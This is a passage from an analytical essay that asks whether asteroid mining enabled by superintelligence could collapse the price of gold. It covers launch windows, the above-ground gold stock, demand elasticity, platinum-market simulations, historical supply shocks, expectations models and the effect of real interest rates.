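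Superintelligence could remove much of the time that this schedule leaves out, including the years that engineers normally spend on design, manufacturing and testing. It could also analyse the scout's measurements within hours. It has much less control over the journeys. An asteroid that takes P years to orbit the Sun lines up with the Earth in the same way again only after

S = 1 / |1 − 1/P| years

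Bennu takes about 1.2 years to orbit the Sun, so Earth and Bennu return to the same relative positions about every 6 years. A company that misses a good opportunity can choose another asteroid or burn more propellant on a less convenient route, and cheap launches would make the extra propellant affordable. But the delay can be long even for a working spacecraft with an experienced team. Hayabusa2 dropped off its sample in 2020 and won't reach its final asteroid until 2031, according to The Planetary Society's *Hayabusa2, Japan's mission to Ryugu and other asteroids*.

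Tianwen-2's times also probably understate how long a gold mining trip would take. Its target, Kamoʻoalewa, stays close to the Earth as both orbit the Sun, which helps keep the trip short. But Kamoʻoalewa may be a piece of the Moon, and lunar rock has even less gold than a common asteroid. The metal-rich asteroid 1986 DA takes about 4.7 years to orbit the Sun and travels well beyond Mars.

The best way to meet the 2032 date would be to skip steps. If superintelligence arrives in mid-2028, a company would have about 20 months to design and build full-scale mines. It could send them to several metallic asteroids at once, without knowing which contained enough gold. Cheap robots and rockets would make this gamble more affordable. If the company instead began with a scout in mid-2028 and followed the faster schedule, the gold would land in mid-2034, or in 2036 if each of the two mines took a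 year to build.

To deliver 36 tonnes of gold, 1% of what the world's mines produce in a year, the company would need 36 ships like the one in the example. It would have to put about 5,000 tonnes into low orbit, which Starship could do in about 50 flights of 100 tonnes each. At the asteroid, 720 tonnes of equipment would then have to process 36 million tonnes of metal in a year, or its own mass every ten and a half minutes. If the equipment ran for five years instead, it would have to process its own mass every 53 minutes, which is more believable, but the gold would arrive four years later.

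## What new supply does to the price of gold

Nearly all the gold ever mined still exists, because gold doesn't rust or decay and few owners throw it away. Economists call this gold the above-ground stock. Buyers use up most other commodities. Drivers burn oil within months of its extraction, for example, so its price depends heavily on current production. Miners can lower the price of gold only by adding a lot to the stock, or by convincing its owners that they will. A shipment of 36 tonnes, which would take 36 ships like the one in the Bennu example, would add only 0.016% to the stock.

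### The gold above ground

The stock came to about 224,200 tonnes at the end of September 2026 and was worth $30 trillion, according to World Gold Council's *Demand and supply*. The council is a trade body of gold-mining companies. It divides the stock as follows:

| Form or owner | Tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jewellery | 98,700 | 44% |
| Bars and coins | 48,100 | 21% |
| Central banks | 39,300 | 18% |
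| Industrial products and gold the council can't classify | 23,800 | 11% |
| Investments traded privately, outside exchanges | 10,000 | 4% |
| Exchange-traded funds (funds that hold gold and sell shares in it) | 4,300 | 2% |

Mines produced 3,672 tonnes of gold in 2025, according to the first estimate in the World Gold Council's *Total gold supply in 2025 increased 1% y/y*. That was about 1.7% of the above-ground stock, which would take 61 years to double at the same rate. Mine output has grown by less than 1% a year on average over the past decade. It has been higher in 2026, at 1,867 tonnes in the first half, according to the World Gold Council, and 1,071 in the third quarter, but that pace still adds less than 2% a year to the stock.

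Buyers took 1,369 tonnes of gold in the third quarter of 2026, including recycled metal, at an average price of $4,262 an ounce, according to Caijing's *世界黄金协会发布的2026年三季度《全球黄金需求趋势》报告* (2026). Central banks bought 321 tonnes, jewellery buyers 313, and buyers of bars and coins 268. Technology companies used only 85 tonnes, or 6%. Nearly everyone else still has their gold and could sell it, so an asteroid miner would compete with existing owners as well as other miners.

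Most owners haven't been eager to sell. The average price rose 44% in 2025, but people sold only 3% more old gold for recycling than the year before. The total stock of gold grew at its usual rate, so supply can't explain such a large rise in price. People wanted to own more gold, and if they came to want less, the price could fall just as quickly, even without asteroid mining.

### Price elasticity of demand

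The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people want to hold or buy when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% fall in price makes people want 0.5% more gold, the elasticity is 0.5. (Economists often leave out the minus sign that shows the two changes go in opposite directions.) For gold, the relevant quantity is the amount people want to hold, because somebody has to own every bar. When new gold arrives, the price has to fall until people are willing to own all of it.

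If the elasticity, ε, is the same at every price, the price varies as the stock to the power of −1/ε:

P₂ / P₁ = (S₂ / S₁)^(−1/ε)

P₁ and S₁ are the price and stock without the new gold, and P₂ and S₂ are the price and stock with it. The price falls more when the elasticity is lower. If the stock grows by 10%, the price falls by 17% at an elasticity of 0.5, by 9% at 1 and by 5% at 2.

If mines on Earth kept producing 3,700 tonnes of gold a year, they would raise the stock from 224,200 tonnes today to 261,200 in ten years. If asteroid miners produced the same amount over that period, the stock would reach 298,200 tonnes instead, which is 14% larger. The first column of results below shows how much this would lower the price. The other two columns show how much gold would have to arrive at once, on top of today's stock, to reduce the price by half or by 90%.

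| Elasticity | Price fall if mine output doubles for ten years | New gold that halves the price | New gold that cuts the price by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 93,000 tonnes | 485,000 tonnes |
| 1 | 12% | 224,000 tonnes | 2.0 million tonnes |
| 2 | 6% | 673,000 tonnes | 22 million tonnes |

Doubling output for a decade would therefore be unpleasant for owners of gold, but few of them would call the fall in price a collapse. The price has already fallen by more than that in 2026. To halve the price within five years, even at an elasticity of 0.5, asteroid miners would have to deliver 18,600 tonnes a year, five times as much as all the mines on Earth. At 1 gram of gold per tonne, they would have to process about 93 billion tonnes of metallic rock over those five years.

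The metal-rich asteroid 1986 DA may hold 130,000 tonnes of gold, which would be enough to halve the price if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, but not if it is 1. At an elasticity of 1, a 90% fall would take more gold than the roughly 1.5 million tonnes in all near-Earth asteroids combined, so miners would have to go to the main belt.

Harvard International Review's *Economics of the Stars* describes a much larger fall, in a Tel Aviv University simulation where a single shipment of space minerals halved the price of gold. By the formula, that shipment would need to contain at least 93,000 tonnes of gold, unless the elasticity of demand were below 0.5. A shipment of ordinary size could halve the price only by frightening existing owners into selling.

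### How elastic is demand?

Most estimates of elasticity concern annual gold purchases. The World Gold Council's *The drivers of Indian gold demand* analysed purchases from 1990 to 2020 in India, one of the largest markets. In the long run, each 1% rise in the rupee price reduced demand by 0.4%. Sharp changes had a larger effect, and a 1% fall within a year raised that year's demand by 1.2%. Shoppers probably hurry to buy when gold looks cheap compared with last month, then get used to the new price.

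Recent jewellery sales suggest an elasticity between these two. In the third quarter of 2026, people bought 17% less jewellery by weight than a year earlier, while Caijing's figures for total demand imply that the price was about 23% higher. If nothing else had changed, the elasticity would be about 0.9. Spending on jewellery rose slightly, as expected with an elasticity below 1.

Annual purchases can respond to price much more than total holdings do. If the price halves, a family may buy twice as much jewellery that year but increase its total collection by only a few percent. The annual figures could therefore overstate the elasticity of demand for the stock, in which case the row for 0.5 would be more accurate than the row for 1.

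Investors are harder to describe with a single number, because some buy when the price is rising and sell when it falls. *Estimating a Cagan-type Demand Function for Gold* used data on gold output and value from 1561 to 1913 to test a simple theory that people hold more gold, measured by its real value, when they expect a better return from it. The data rejected the theory, and the estimated relationship was the opposite of what it predicted. This is a good reason to treat the table's percentages as rough estimates.

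No one has observed how much gold people would want at a tenth of today's price. Engineers might use it for wiring and for coatings that don't corrode, which would slow the price's fall. But some people like gold jewellery because it is expensive, and they might lose interest. The formula also assumes that demand at each price stays the same, although the World Gold Council's *The long term system* finds that the size of the world economy is the main long-run influence on the gold price.

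### How mines on Earth would respond

The table assumes that existing mines keep working, but some would close as the price fell. Hein and colleagues accounted for this in their model of asteroid platinum with a number, k, which is how many kilograms Earth's mines cut from their output for each kilogram an asteroid miner sells. If k is 1, the asteroid metal replaces metal from Earth and the price doesn't change, while if k is 0, all of the asteroid metal adds to the total supply.

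*A Note on Government Gold Policies* (Henderson and Salant, 1997) shows how large this effect can be. It estimates what would have happened to the price if every government had sold its gold at once. Governments then owned about 1.1 billion ounces, or 34,000 tonnes, nearly as much as ten years of asteroid mining would add in the example above. With the paper's elasticity of 0.98 and about 2.5 billion ounces in private hands, the formula alone would predict a price fall of about 30%. In the paper's model, the price falls only 12%, from $350 an ounce to $309, because the mines shut down immediately and don't reopen for eleven years.

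Their mines closed so readily because extracting an ounce cost $300, or 86% of the price before the sale. Owners could earn more by leaving the ore in the ground until the price recovered. Gold mining is far more profitable now. The average mine spent $1,605 an ounce to keep producing in the third quarter of 2025, according to the World Gold Council. *Gold demand remains near record highs as central bank buying surges 42%* (Christensen, 2026) reports a price a little below $4,000 in early November 2026. The price could fall by about 60% before it no longer covered the average mine's cost.

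So k would probably be close to zero for the first asteroid gold. It would rise later, because the $1,605 excludes most of the cost of building new mines, and companies would stop building them well before they closed the old ones. But mines can't cut output by more than the 3,700 tonnes a year they produce. If asteroid miners delivered 10,000 tonnes a year, the stock would grow much faster than it does today even if every mine on Earth closed.

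### The platinum-market model

The most detailed recent model of how asteroid mining would affect a metal's price covers the platinum-group metals. Nachtrieb and Smith, two system dynamics specialists with ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked what would happen to these metals if AstroForge showed that it could mine them profitably. System dynamics simulates quantities that change each other over time, such as profits that attract investment and investment that eventually reduces profits.

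They began with a rough calculation for a market that buys 400 tonnes a year. A producer's gross margin, gm, is the share of the price left after costs, so the price is P = C / (1 − gm), where C is the cost. They compared today's market with the market at the most profitable moment of the shift to asteroid mining and after the shift is complete.

| | Today | Peak profit | All mining in space |
|---|---|---|---|
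| Price per tonne | $60 million | $60 million | $11 million |
| Average cost per tonne | $54 million | $12 million | $10 million |
| Gross margin | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Annual sales | $24 billion | $24 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Annual profit | $2.4 billion | $19.2 billion | $0.44 billion |

The price of gold falls by about 80%. The industry's profit rises eightfold while the price is still high, then drops to less than a fifth of its initial level.

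The simulation calculates the path between these points. It sorts producers into three groups by cost. Mines in places like the United States are the most expensive, the large mines of South Africa and Russia are in the middle, and asteroid mines are the cheapest. The capacity and costs of the mines on Earth stay fixed. Asteroid capacity starts small and grows through investment, which speeds up when asteroid miners' margins are far above the industry's norm. At each moment, the simulation finds the price at which producers want to sell as much as customers want to buy.

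*Asteroid Mining Will Crash the Platinum Market* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes a 20-year simulation of the platinum market. At first the asteroid miners sell at the old price and attract more and more investors. Once they produce enough to lower the price, the American mines lose their customers, followed by the South African and Russian mines. The lower price also creates new demand, so the market ends up much larger in tonnes. Investment dwindles as the price approaches the asteroid miners' costs. Asteroid metal takes over the whole market in about 15 years, and the price falls by more than 75%.

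The size of that fall depends mainly on what Nachtrieb and Smith assumed about costs. They took a margin of about 80% from AstroForge's untested expectations for its own business. If mining an asteroid cost $50 million a tonne instead of $10 million, the same formula would give a final price of $56 million, a barely noticeable change. They also treated the asteroids' reserves as practically unlimited and showed only one example scenario, without testing other assumptions. The model counts time from the first profitable demonstration, so it can't be used to tell whether prices would fall in the early 2030s or the 2060s.

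In *Asteroid Mining and the Market for Platinum, a speculative analysis*, Kieck (2021) compared three scenarios for asteroid platinum up to 2050. Kieck concluded that space-mined platinum could affect the market significantly, depending on how quickly companies learn to mine larger asteroids.

### What carries over to gold

Some of this should hold for gold too. If asteroid miners could extract it for a fifth of today's price, the first of them would make large profits, others would follow, and the mines on Earth with the highest costs would be the first to become unprofitable. The price would keep falling towards the asteroid miners' costs for as long as they could expand profitably.

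The timetable doesn't apply to gold, because customers for platinum-group metals mostly use them in industry, above all in catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust. These customers need new metal every year. In the rough calculation, asteroid miners can therefore supply that whole market by delivering 400 tonnes a year. But if they delivered 3,700 tonnes of gold a year and every gold mine on Earth closed, the stock of gold would grow no faster than it does now, and the price wouldn't need to fall.

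To lower the price of gold by the same proportion as in the table, from 60 to 11, asteroid miners would have to enlarge the total stock of gold. At an elasticity of 1, this would take about a million tonnes of new gold, or 270 years of today's mine output. Even at 0.5, it would take 300,000 tonnes, or 81 years of output. A gold rush in space could therefore last longer than a platinum rush and earn the miners far more, because the price would fall more slowly as they increased production.

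The difference is one of degree, since recyclers recover platinum from old cars and some investors hold platinum bars. Gold is also more vulnerable to expectations about future prices, because an investor who expects gold to be cheap in ten years may sell today, while a carmaker needs palladium this year whatever it will cost in ten years.

### Earlier supply shocks

People have several times before discovered how to get much more of something valuable. The figures below are approximate. Silver and gold were money at the time, so their figures show the fall in how many goods the metal could buy.

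| Supply shock | What changed | Fall in value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American silver | About 17,000 tonnes reached Spain officially from 1503 to 1660 | Two thirds to three quarters, in Spain | The sixteenth century |
| Gold rushes after 1848 | World output rose from about 55 to 200 tonnes a year | 9–15% | About 12 years |
| Aluminium after 1886 | A new process made it cheap to extract | 84% | 1888–1893 |
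| Laboratory-grown diamonds | Factories learned to grow large, clear stones cheaply | More than 80% | 2016–2024 |

Spanish prices rose three- to fourfold over the sixteenth century, as silver poured in from mines in Mexico and Bolivia. That is an average of less than 1.5% a year, so silver coins lost much of their value over a lifetime but very little in any one year. Europe's growing population also pushed up the price of food, so the new silver caused only part of the rise.

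The closest precedent for asteroid gold is the discoveries in California and Australia, which nearly quadrupled the world's gold output within a few years. The effect on gold's value was surprisingly mild. In 1863 the economist William Stanley Jevons estimated that gold had lost at least 9% of its purchasing power, and more likely about 15%. Some of the new gold went into French coins, where it replaced silver.

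Governments also promised to exchange their currencies for gold at a fixed rate, so its official price couldn't drop. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco explains that whenever new discoveries threatened to push the price down, monetary authorities bought all the gold they were offered. Central banks no longer have to do this. Christensen reports that they bought more as the price fell from its peak in early 2026, but the World Gold Council warned that this doesn't guarantee a minimum price.

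The best precedent for Aschenbrenner's forecast is aluminium. It was a luxury until 1886, when Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found a way to extract it with electricity. Its American price fell from $4.86 a pound in 1888 to $0.78 in 1893. But aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, and only a cheap way to extract it was missing. The new output also had hardly any existing metal to compete with. World production grew from at most a few tens of tonnes a year to several thousand by 1900, and a single year's output could exceed all the aluminium made before the discovery.

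Diamonds, like gold, have a large above-ground stock, and their recent price history is less reassuring for owners of gold. A one-carat laboratory-grown diamond cost more than $5,000 in 2016 and less than $1,000 in 2024. Natural diamonds lost much less of their value, but old gold would fall as far as new gold because buyers can't tell them apart. However, laboratory-grown diamonds fell in price because they became cheaper to make, and a factory can produce another in a few weeks from cheap carbon. No one has found a comparably cheap source of gold.

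### Would miners hold back supply?

The usual objection is that a sensible company with a huge supply of gold would sell it slowly to avoid driving down the price. De Beers did this with diamonds for much of the twentieth century, when it controlled most of the world's supply and stored stones it didn't want to sell. Behind the Black's *Two nearby asteroids found with more precious metals* quotes a study that considered selling the metals from the asteroid 1986 DA over 50 years. It valued the precious metals at about $233 billion a year, after a rough allowance for falling prices.

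Selling the asteroid's gold slowly would reduce the fall in price. If all 130,000 tonnes arrived at once, the price would fall by 37% at an elasticity of 1. If they were spread over 50 years, at 2,600 tonnes a year, the Earth's mines would enlarge the stock in the meantime, so the price at the end would be only 24% lower than without the asteroid's gold.

But an asteroid miner has less reason for restraint than De Beers had, because other people own the gold that would lose its value. Suppose a single company could mine any amount for nothing, and the elasticity is 0.5. If it sells q tonnes, its revenue is

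q × P₁ × (S₁ / (S₁ + q))²

The company's revenue is highest when q equals S₁, the existing stock, so it would keep selling until it had sold 224,200 tonnes and the price had dropped by 75%. At an elasticity of 1 or more, every additional tonne would add to its revenue. In practice, it would stop sooner because of mining costs and because it would not want to wait decades for most of its money. Still, even a monopolist could profit from causing a collapse.

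Competition makes it even harder for companies to hold gold back. If one company among many brings home 36 tonnes, worth about $4.6 billion, selling it lowers the price by about 0.03% at an elasticity of 0.5, which costs the company roughly $1.5 million. If the company instead keeps the gold in a vault to protect the price, it gives up $4.6 billion in sales and mostly helps its rivals. The companies could agree to limit their output, but each would be tempted to cheat, competition law forbids such agreements in many countries, and nobody could stop a newcomer from landing on another asteroid.

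Ordinary gold miners already face this problem. World Gold Council analysts think miners are unlikely to be able to manipulate the price, according to Kitco News' *Gold supply and price are extremely resistant to depletion or potential manipulation* (2026). The size of the stock helps explain why. If every mine on Earth stopped for a year, the stock would be less than 2% smaller than otherwise, and the formula gives a price rise of less than 4% even at an elasticity of 0.5.

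If asteroid gold costs $3,000 an ounce to produce, competition among asteroid miners can't hold the price at $400 for long. *Prospects for Mining Asteroids* (Dahl, Gilbert and Lange, 2019) models when companies would enter the business. According to New Space Economy's summary of the model, space mining has high fixed costs and low costs for each additional kilogram, so a company enters only if it expects the price to exceed its average total cost. Companies that have already paid for their spacecraft will keep selling at almost any price, but no one will pay for new spacecraft once the price no longer covers the full cost.

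The first successful company might have no competitors for several years and could hold back supply during that time. But with only a few dozen tonnes a year to sell, it would have little reason to do so.

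## When the price would fall: expectations, interest rates and demand

The price of gold could begin to collapse when investors start to believe in asteroid mining, possibly well before anyone does it. Gold lasts indefinitely and costs little to store, so its price today depends on what people think others will pay for it years from now. If owners expect gold to be cheap in 2033, they will try to sell in 2032, and anyone who foresees this will try to sell in 2031. Gold could also fall for reasons unrelated to asteroids, above all higher interest rates.

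### The threat of government gold sales

In the early 1970s, gold owners worried that governments might sell their reserves, which were about 25 times the record annual output of the world's mines. In March 1968 central banks had stopped using these reserves to hold the market price steady, and from then on they could have sold some at any time. They sold little or none before December 1974, when the United States announced its first auction. Yet Salant and Henderson (1978), in *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold*, argued that the possibility of sales had been moving the price for years.

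Their model asks what would persuade an owner to keep gold for another year despite this risk. The answer is an equation:

P₀ = [α × f + (1 − α) × P₁] / (1 + r)

P₀ is the price today, and P₁ is next year's price if the government doesn't sell. If it does sell, the price drops to f. The chance of a sale during the year is α, and r is the real interest rate. Suppose gold costs $100 today, the real interest rate is 3%, and there is a 5% chance of a sale that would cut the price to $20. Then P₁ must be (103 − 1) / 0.95, or about $107.40. Gold has to gain 7.4% in a year without a sale, because otherwise its owners would do better to sell it and collect interest.

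The threat therefore lowers the price at first and then makes it rise faster than the interest rate until the bad news arrives. Salant and Henderson saw this pattern in the actual price. Newspapers reported in August 1972 that the US Treasury and the International Monetary Fund were considering gold sales, and in July 1973 that an international committee on monetary reform favoured them. The price dropped sharply both times, though no government sold anything, and later rose above its previous high. This evidence is suggestive, but inflation and the end of fixed exchange rates also affected the gold price in those years, and the paper didn't estimate how much each contributed.

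Salant and Henderson noted that the same model applies when people expect explorers to find new deposits. The main difference between asteroid gold and government gold is that owners would get more notice of asteroid gold. A treasury can auction bars within weeks, while a mining company would have to publicise its successes to raise money. The price would probably fall in steps as a scout found rich metal, a pilot mine worked and investors paid for a larger one. Even on the fastest schedule for a landing in December 2032, owners would have almost three years to sell between the end of the pilot mine's test and the gold's arrival.

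Investors already react to technology that is still in development. On 3 December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that quantum computers were an emerging threat to the cryptography that protects digital systems. Christensen (2026) reports in *Gold’s recovery faces a critical test* that cryptocurrency markets became unsettled and gold rose above $3,700 an ounce as some investors looked for safety.

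But expectations alone couldn't keep gold cheap. Suppose asteroid gold would cost $2,000 an ounce to deliver, and frightened owners drove the price down to $800. Investors would refuse to pay for the mine, gold would stay scarce, and anyone who had bought at $800 would make a large profit. For a collapse to last, people have to believe that asteroid gold will be both reachable and cheap to produce.

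### What a possible collapse would cost today

Let V be what gold would be worth today if nobody thought a collapse was possible. Now suppose that, with probability p, its price will fall to one fifth of what it would otherwise have been. On average, an owner can expect this fraction of the future price without a collapse:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p

If investors care only about average returns, gold is worth V × (1 − 0.8p) today. At a probability of 50%, that is 60% of V.

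The date of the collapse doesn't appear in the formula because, without a collapse, the price would have to rise as fast as investors' required return, which exactly offsets the discount for waiting. This holds only if owners get nothing from gold except its resale price. But some people enjoy wearing it, and others feel more secure owning it. If those benefits are worth 2% of its value each year and the collapse is eight years away, a 50% probability of collapse lowers today's value to about 66% of V instead of 60%.

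The formula also leaves out attitudes to risk. Investors usually pay less for an asset that might lose most of its value. But if superintelligence caused the collapse, many investors would probably have grown rich from other investments by then, so they might mind the loss less.

A fifth of the price gold would otherwise have reached may also be much more than a fifth of today's price. An economy that grows 10% a year is 2.6 times as large after ten years. If the gold price would otherwise have risen in proportion, a fall to a fifth of that level would leave it at about half of today's price, adjusted for inflation.

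The table applies the formula to the price on 4 December 2026, which Christensen reports as $3,782 an ounce.

| Probability of a fall to one fifth | Today's price as a share of V | V if gold costs $3,782 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | $3,940 |
| 10% | 92% | $4,110 |
| 25% | 80% | $4,730 |
| 50% | 60% | $6,300 |
| 100% | 20% | $18,910 |

An investor could take asteroid mining seriously and still have little reason to sell gold. Suppose they see a 20% chance that people will be able to mine asteroids in the early 2030s, and a 10% chance that gold will then fall to a fifth of its expected price. The combined probability is 2%, which lowers gold's value by 1.6%, or about $60 an ounce. The price rose by nearly that much, $54, on 2 December alone, according to Kitco News' *Gold gains $54, silver jumps over 3% despite rising yields* (2026).

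### What the market price reveals

We can't tell from the price alone which row of the table is right, because nobody can observe V. A price of $3,782 could mean that investors dismiss the forecast and think gold is worth about that much. It could also mean that they give a collapse even odds and would otherwise pay $6,300, though this is hard to believe, since few investors have discussed asteroid gold.

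Changes in the price are a little more informative. If the letter had persuaded investors to raise their probability estimate from zero to 10%, gold would have dropped by 8%. It rose by about 10.5% between its late-November low and 4 December, while news of the letter was spreading. But other news could easily have hidden a small effect. On 4 December the US government reported that the economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November; economists had expected a gain of 92,000. Weak employment makes the Federal Reserve less likely to keep raising interest rates, which supports the gold price.

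Gold analysts explained the recovery in these ordinary terms. In *Wall Street abandons bearish bias after gold flirts with $3,800* (Hoffman, 2026), Marc Chandler of Bannockburn Global Forex discussed past highs and lows on the price chart, and James Stanley of Forex.com discussed the Federal Reserve's next projections. Their comments concern the coming weeks, not the 2030s, so they neither rebut nor support Aschenbrenner's forecast.

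Futures prices don't help much either in judging whether investors expect a collapse. A dealer can buy gold today, store it and deliver it in 2033, so a 2033 contract stays close to today's price plus interest and storage, whatever people expect. Shares in gold mines could be more revealing. If investors expected a collapse in the early 2030s, they would pay far less, relative to current profits, for a mine with ore until 2050 than for one that will run out in 2031. The comparison would have to allow for differences in mining costs and political risk.

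### Does Aschenbrenner's fund bet against gold?

Press accounts of the letter report no position against gold. The fund's main bets are on Anthropic and robots, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). Aschenbrenner expects to resume short selling one day. The fund's quarterly filings couldn't rule out a position against gold, because US rules require it to list the shares and certain options it owns but not its short positions or futures contracts.

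Even if Aschenbrenner is confident in the forecast, he has good reason not to bet against gold yet. In the example above, gold gains 7.4% in a year without bad news, and a short seller would lose that amount, apart from any interest earned on the proceeds. If the forecast proved right in 2032, the gain might not cover years of such losses. A fund that nearly collapsed in July because of borrowed money is also poorly placed to wait. The lack of a reported bet is therefore weak evidence about how strongly he believes the forecast.

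### Higher real interest rates

The gold passage may overlook that rising real interest rates could lower the price of gold sooner than asteroid mining would. Aschenbrenner expects rising real rates to ruin long-dated bonds, and his imaginary investor then turns to gold. But gold pays no interest. Someone holding $10,000 in gold gives up $100 a year in income when safe bonds return 1% a year after inflation, and $600 when they return 6%.

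The economists Barsky and Summers used this idea to explain why interest rates and consumer prices tended to rise and fall together under the gold standard. When the return on other investments rises, gold becomes less attractive and buys fewer goods. Under a gold standard, money is defined as a weight of gold, so prices rise. They also found support for the theory in data on gold and real interest rates from their own time.

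Later evidence is less consistent. In *Gold Price and U.S. Interest Rates*, LeCompte summarises a 2013 paper in which Claude Erb and Campbell Harvey compared gold with US Treasury yields. From 1975 to 1980 gold tended to rise when yields rose. From 1980 to 1999 there was no relationship, and from 1999 to 2013 gold fell sharply when yields rose. For the period after the US government began selling inflation-protected bonds in 1997, a simple statistical model based on yields accounted for more than 72% of the variation in gold's price. In *Gold's Value as an Investment*, Jermann also reproduced the main swings since 2007 with a model fitted to ten-year real rates.

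A rise in real interest rates from 2% to 7% would lower gold's price by 62% if gold behaved like a 20-year zero-coupon bond, and by 38% if it behaved like a 10-year one. Gold has no final payment date, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show that higher rates alone could come close to collapsing the price.

However, a jump in interest rates would hurt people who already own gold more than the investor in the letter. Gold and bonds would fall together, so someone who sold bonds after the fall and bought gold would pay the reduced price, and would lose money only if rates continued to rise.

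Jermann's model also shows how high interest rates and asteroid mining could reinforce each other in a collapse of the gold price. When investors no longer want gold, they can still sell it to jewellers and manufacturers, whose demand limits how far the price can fall. High interest rates leave that limit largely unchanged, but asteroid gold would let the price fall further, because jewellers who already have plenty of metal will pay less for more.

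### Why the link has weakened since 2022

Ten-year inflation-protected US bonds yielded about −1% at the start of 2022 and about 1.7% by the end of 2023. Over the same period, gold rose from about $1,800 an ounce to more than $2,000, although the pattern of the previous two decades implied a steep drop. Its largest gains came later.

Erb and Harvey proposed in a 2024 paper that heavy buying by central banks, exchange-traded funds and even Costco shoppers had apparently doubled gold's inflation-adjusted price. Marginal Revolution quoted the paper in *The new economics of gold investment?* (2024).

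Many of the new buyers also have little reason to follow American interest rates. Chinese investors bought a record 314 tonnes of bars and coins in the first half of 2026, partly because Chinese bonds paid little and the property market was weak, according to Kitco News' *Gold demand proves resilient despite Q2 selloff* (2026). North American funds sold gold over the same period, as US yields rose. Both groups may have been comparing gold with the interest they could earn at home. If so, the theory is sound, but US yields have become a worse measure of the interest buyers give up by holding gold.

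The effect on gold also depends on why yields rise. In Kitco News' *Gold's renewed momentum is sending a warning about America’s $40 trillion debt* (2026), Aakash Doshi of State Street argues that when investors demand more interest because they distrust a government's finances, they may also want gold as protection. The asset manager Schroders bought gold in August 2026 despite high real yields, partly because of concern about government debt, inflation and currencies (Kitco News' *Schroders turns bullish on gold* (2026)). Aschenbrenner expects rates to rise because of rapid growth, which should make government debt easier to repay, so Doshi's exception would do little to support the gold price in the letter's scenario.

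The new buyers seem to have raised the price of gold at any given interest rate, but further increases in rates still push it down. The Swiss bank UBS blames higher real rates for part of gold's poor performance in 2026, according to *Gold’s ‘disappointing year’ prompts UBS to cut year-end price forecast to $4,250/oz* (Hoffman, 2026).

Erb and Harvey (2013) found in *The Golden Dilemma* that when gold was expensive compared with consumer prices, its later returns tended to be poor. They allowed that emerging economies might break the pattern by building up their reserves, as several have since done. A newer paper summarised in Quantpedia's *Understanding Gold* still finds that gold returns to its usual purchasing power in the long run. Gold fell from a peak of about $850 an ounce in January 1980 to about $250 in 1999, losing more than four fifths of its purchasing power. A surge in supply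 did not cause that decline, so a similar fall by 2035 wouldn't prove Aschenbrenner right about asteroids.

### Central banks and frightened investors

Central banks are the buyers that could do most to prevent a collapse. Their purchases slowed to 863 tonnes in 2025 and 57 tonnes in the first quarter of 2026, then recovered to 289 tonnes in the second, according to the World Gold Council's *Gold Demand Trends Q2 2026* (2026). Yicai Global's *Central Banks’ Gold Purchases, Gold ETF Inflows Support Global Gold Demand* (2026) reports that central banks bought more in the third quarter than in any quarter since late 2024, mainly to diversify their reserves and manage risk.

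Central bank buying could easily absorb the first asteroid shipments, but at the 2025 pace it would take up less than 5% of what asteroid miners would have to deliver to halve the price within five years. Central banks might also sell. Gold makes up about 27% of official reserves, so an 80% fall in its price would wipe out more than a fifth of the reserves' total value, and a bank that saw this coming might sell before others did. Salant and Henderson recall that in 1974 the *New York Times* called official gold a "sword of Damocles" over the price. Central banks still own 39,300 tonnes, and they could sell more in a year than asteroid miners could deliver in decades at 36 tonnes a year.

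Fear might keep investors buying gold. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, it could put people out of work, ruin large companies and unsettle relations between governments, and investors usually want gold at such times. Gold's owners also don't depend on a company or computer network that AI might disrupt. The price could therefore rise sharply for several years during the upheaval, contrary to the forecast, before any asteroid metal reached the market.

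Gold doesn't always rise when investors are frightened, because people in a panic sell whatever they can, and gold is easy to sell. According to Christensen's *Gold risks falling into the low $3,000s* (2026), November 2026 was gold's worst month since 2016, partly because investors sold it to cover losses on technology shares.

### Other forecasts for gold in an age of AI

Gold fell along with technology shares in November, which also counts against a popular rival forecast, at least in the short run. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, thinks AI shares are in a gigantic bubble that has drawn money away from gold, and he expects gold to benefit when the bubble bursts (Kitco News' *AI bubble’s burst could ignite gold's next bull leg* (2026)). A longer slump in technology shares might still help gold, because the forced selling would end and the Federal Reserve might cut interest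 rates.

Tavi Costa, who runs Azuria Capital, comes closest to Aschenbrenner's view, though he doesn't mention asteroids. In a June interview with Kitco News (2026), Costa argued that AI is inflationary while companies compete for the metals and electricity they need for data centres and power grids. Once those are built, he expects AI to make goods cheaper, and said "I do not want to own hard assets in that environment." Hard assets are physical things such as metals and property. His reasoning suggests that gold could do well until the early 2030s and badly afterwards, though he gave no date for the change. He also expected interest rate cuts, but the Federal Reserve raised rates three months later.

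Kevin Smith of Crescat Capital forecasts a gold price of $20,000 an ounce, based partly on a comparison of the world's money supply with the above-ground stock of gold. Kitco News' *Gold price is going to $20,000* (2026) reports that he expects the money supply to grow by at least 7% a year, which could bring gold to the target in about four years. But 7% annual growth would increase the money supply by only 31% in that time, while gold would have to rise more than fourfold from about $4,400. Most of the increase depends on Smith's other assumption, that gold will come to back the entire money supply. If asteroid mining made the stock of gold five times as large, the $20,000 target would fall to $4,000.

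UBS expects gold to be at $5,000 at the end of 2027 and about $4,000 in the long run. The bank therefore doesn't expect a collapse, but it may still consider one possible. Bank forecasts usually describe what analysts think most likely, so UBS could give asteroid mining a 10% chance without changing its forecast.

Elon Musk made a more radical prediction in June 2026, claiming that "mass and energy will take the place of dollars" and describing lunar factories and AI running on solar power (IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Mass and Energy Will Replace Dollar* (2026)). His company SpaceX would profit from moving industry into space. If he is right, a dollar price for gold might stop meaning much, and it would be more useful to measure how much energy or how many goods an ounce could buy. Gold has mass, but most of its present value comes from scarcity and from people's trust that others will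 want it, so people who valued materials for their practical uses might prefer iron.
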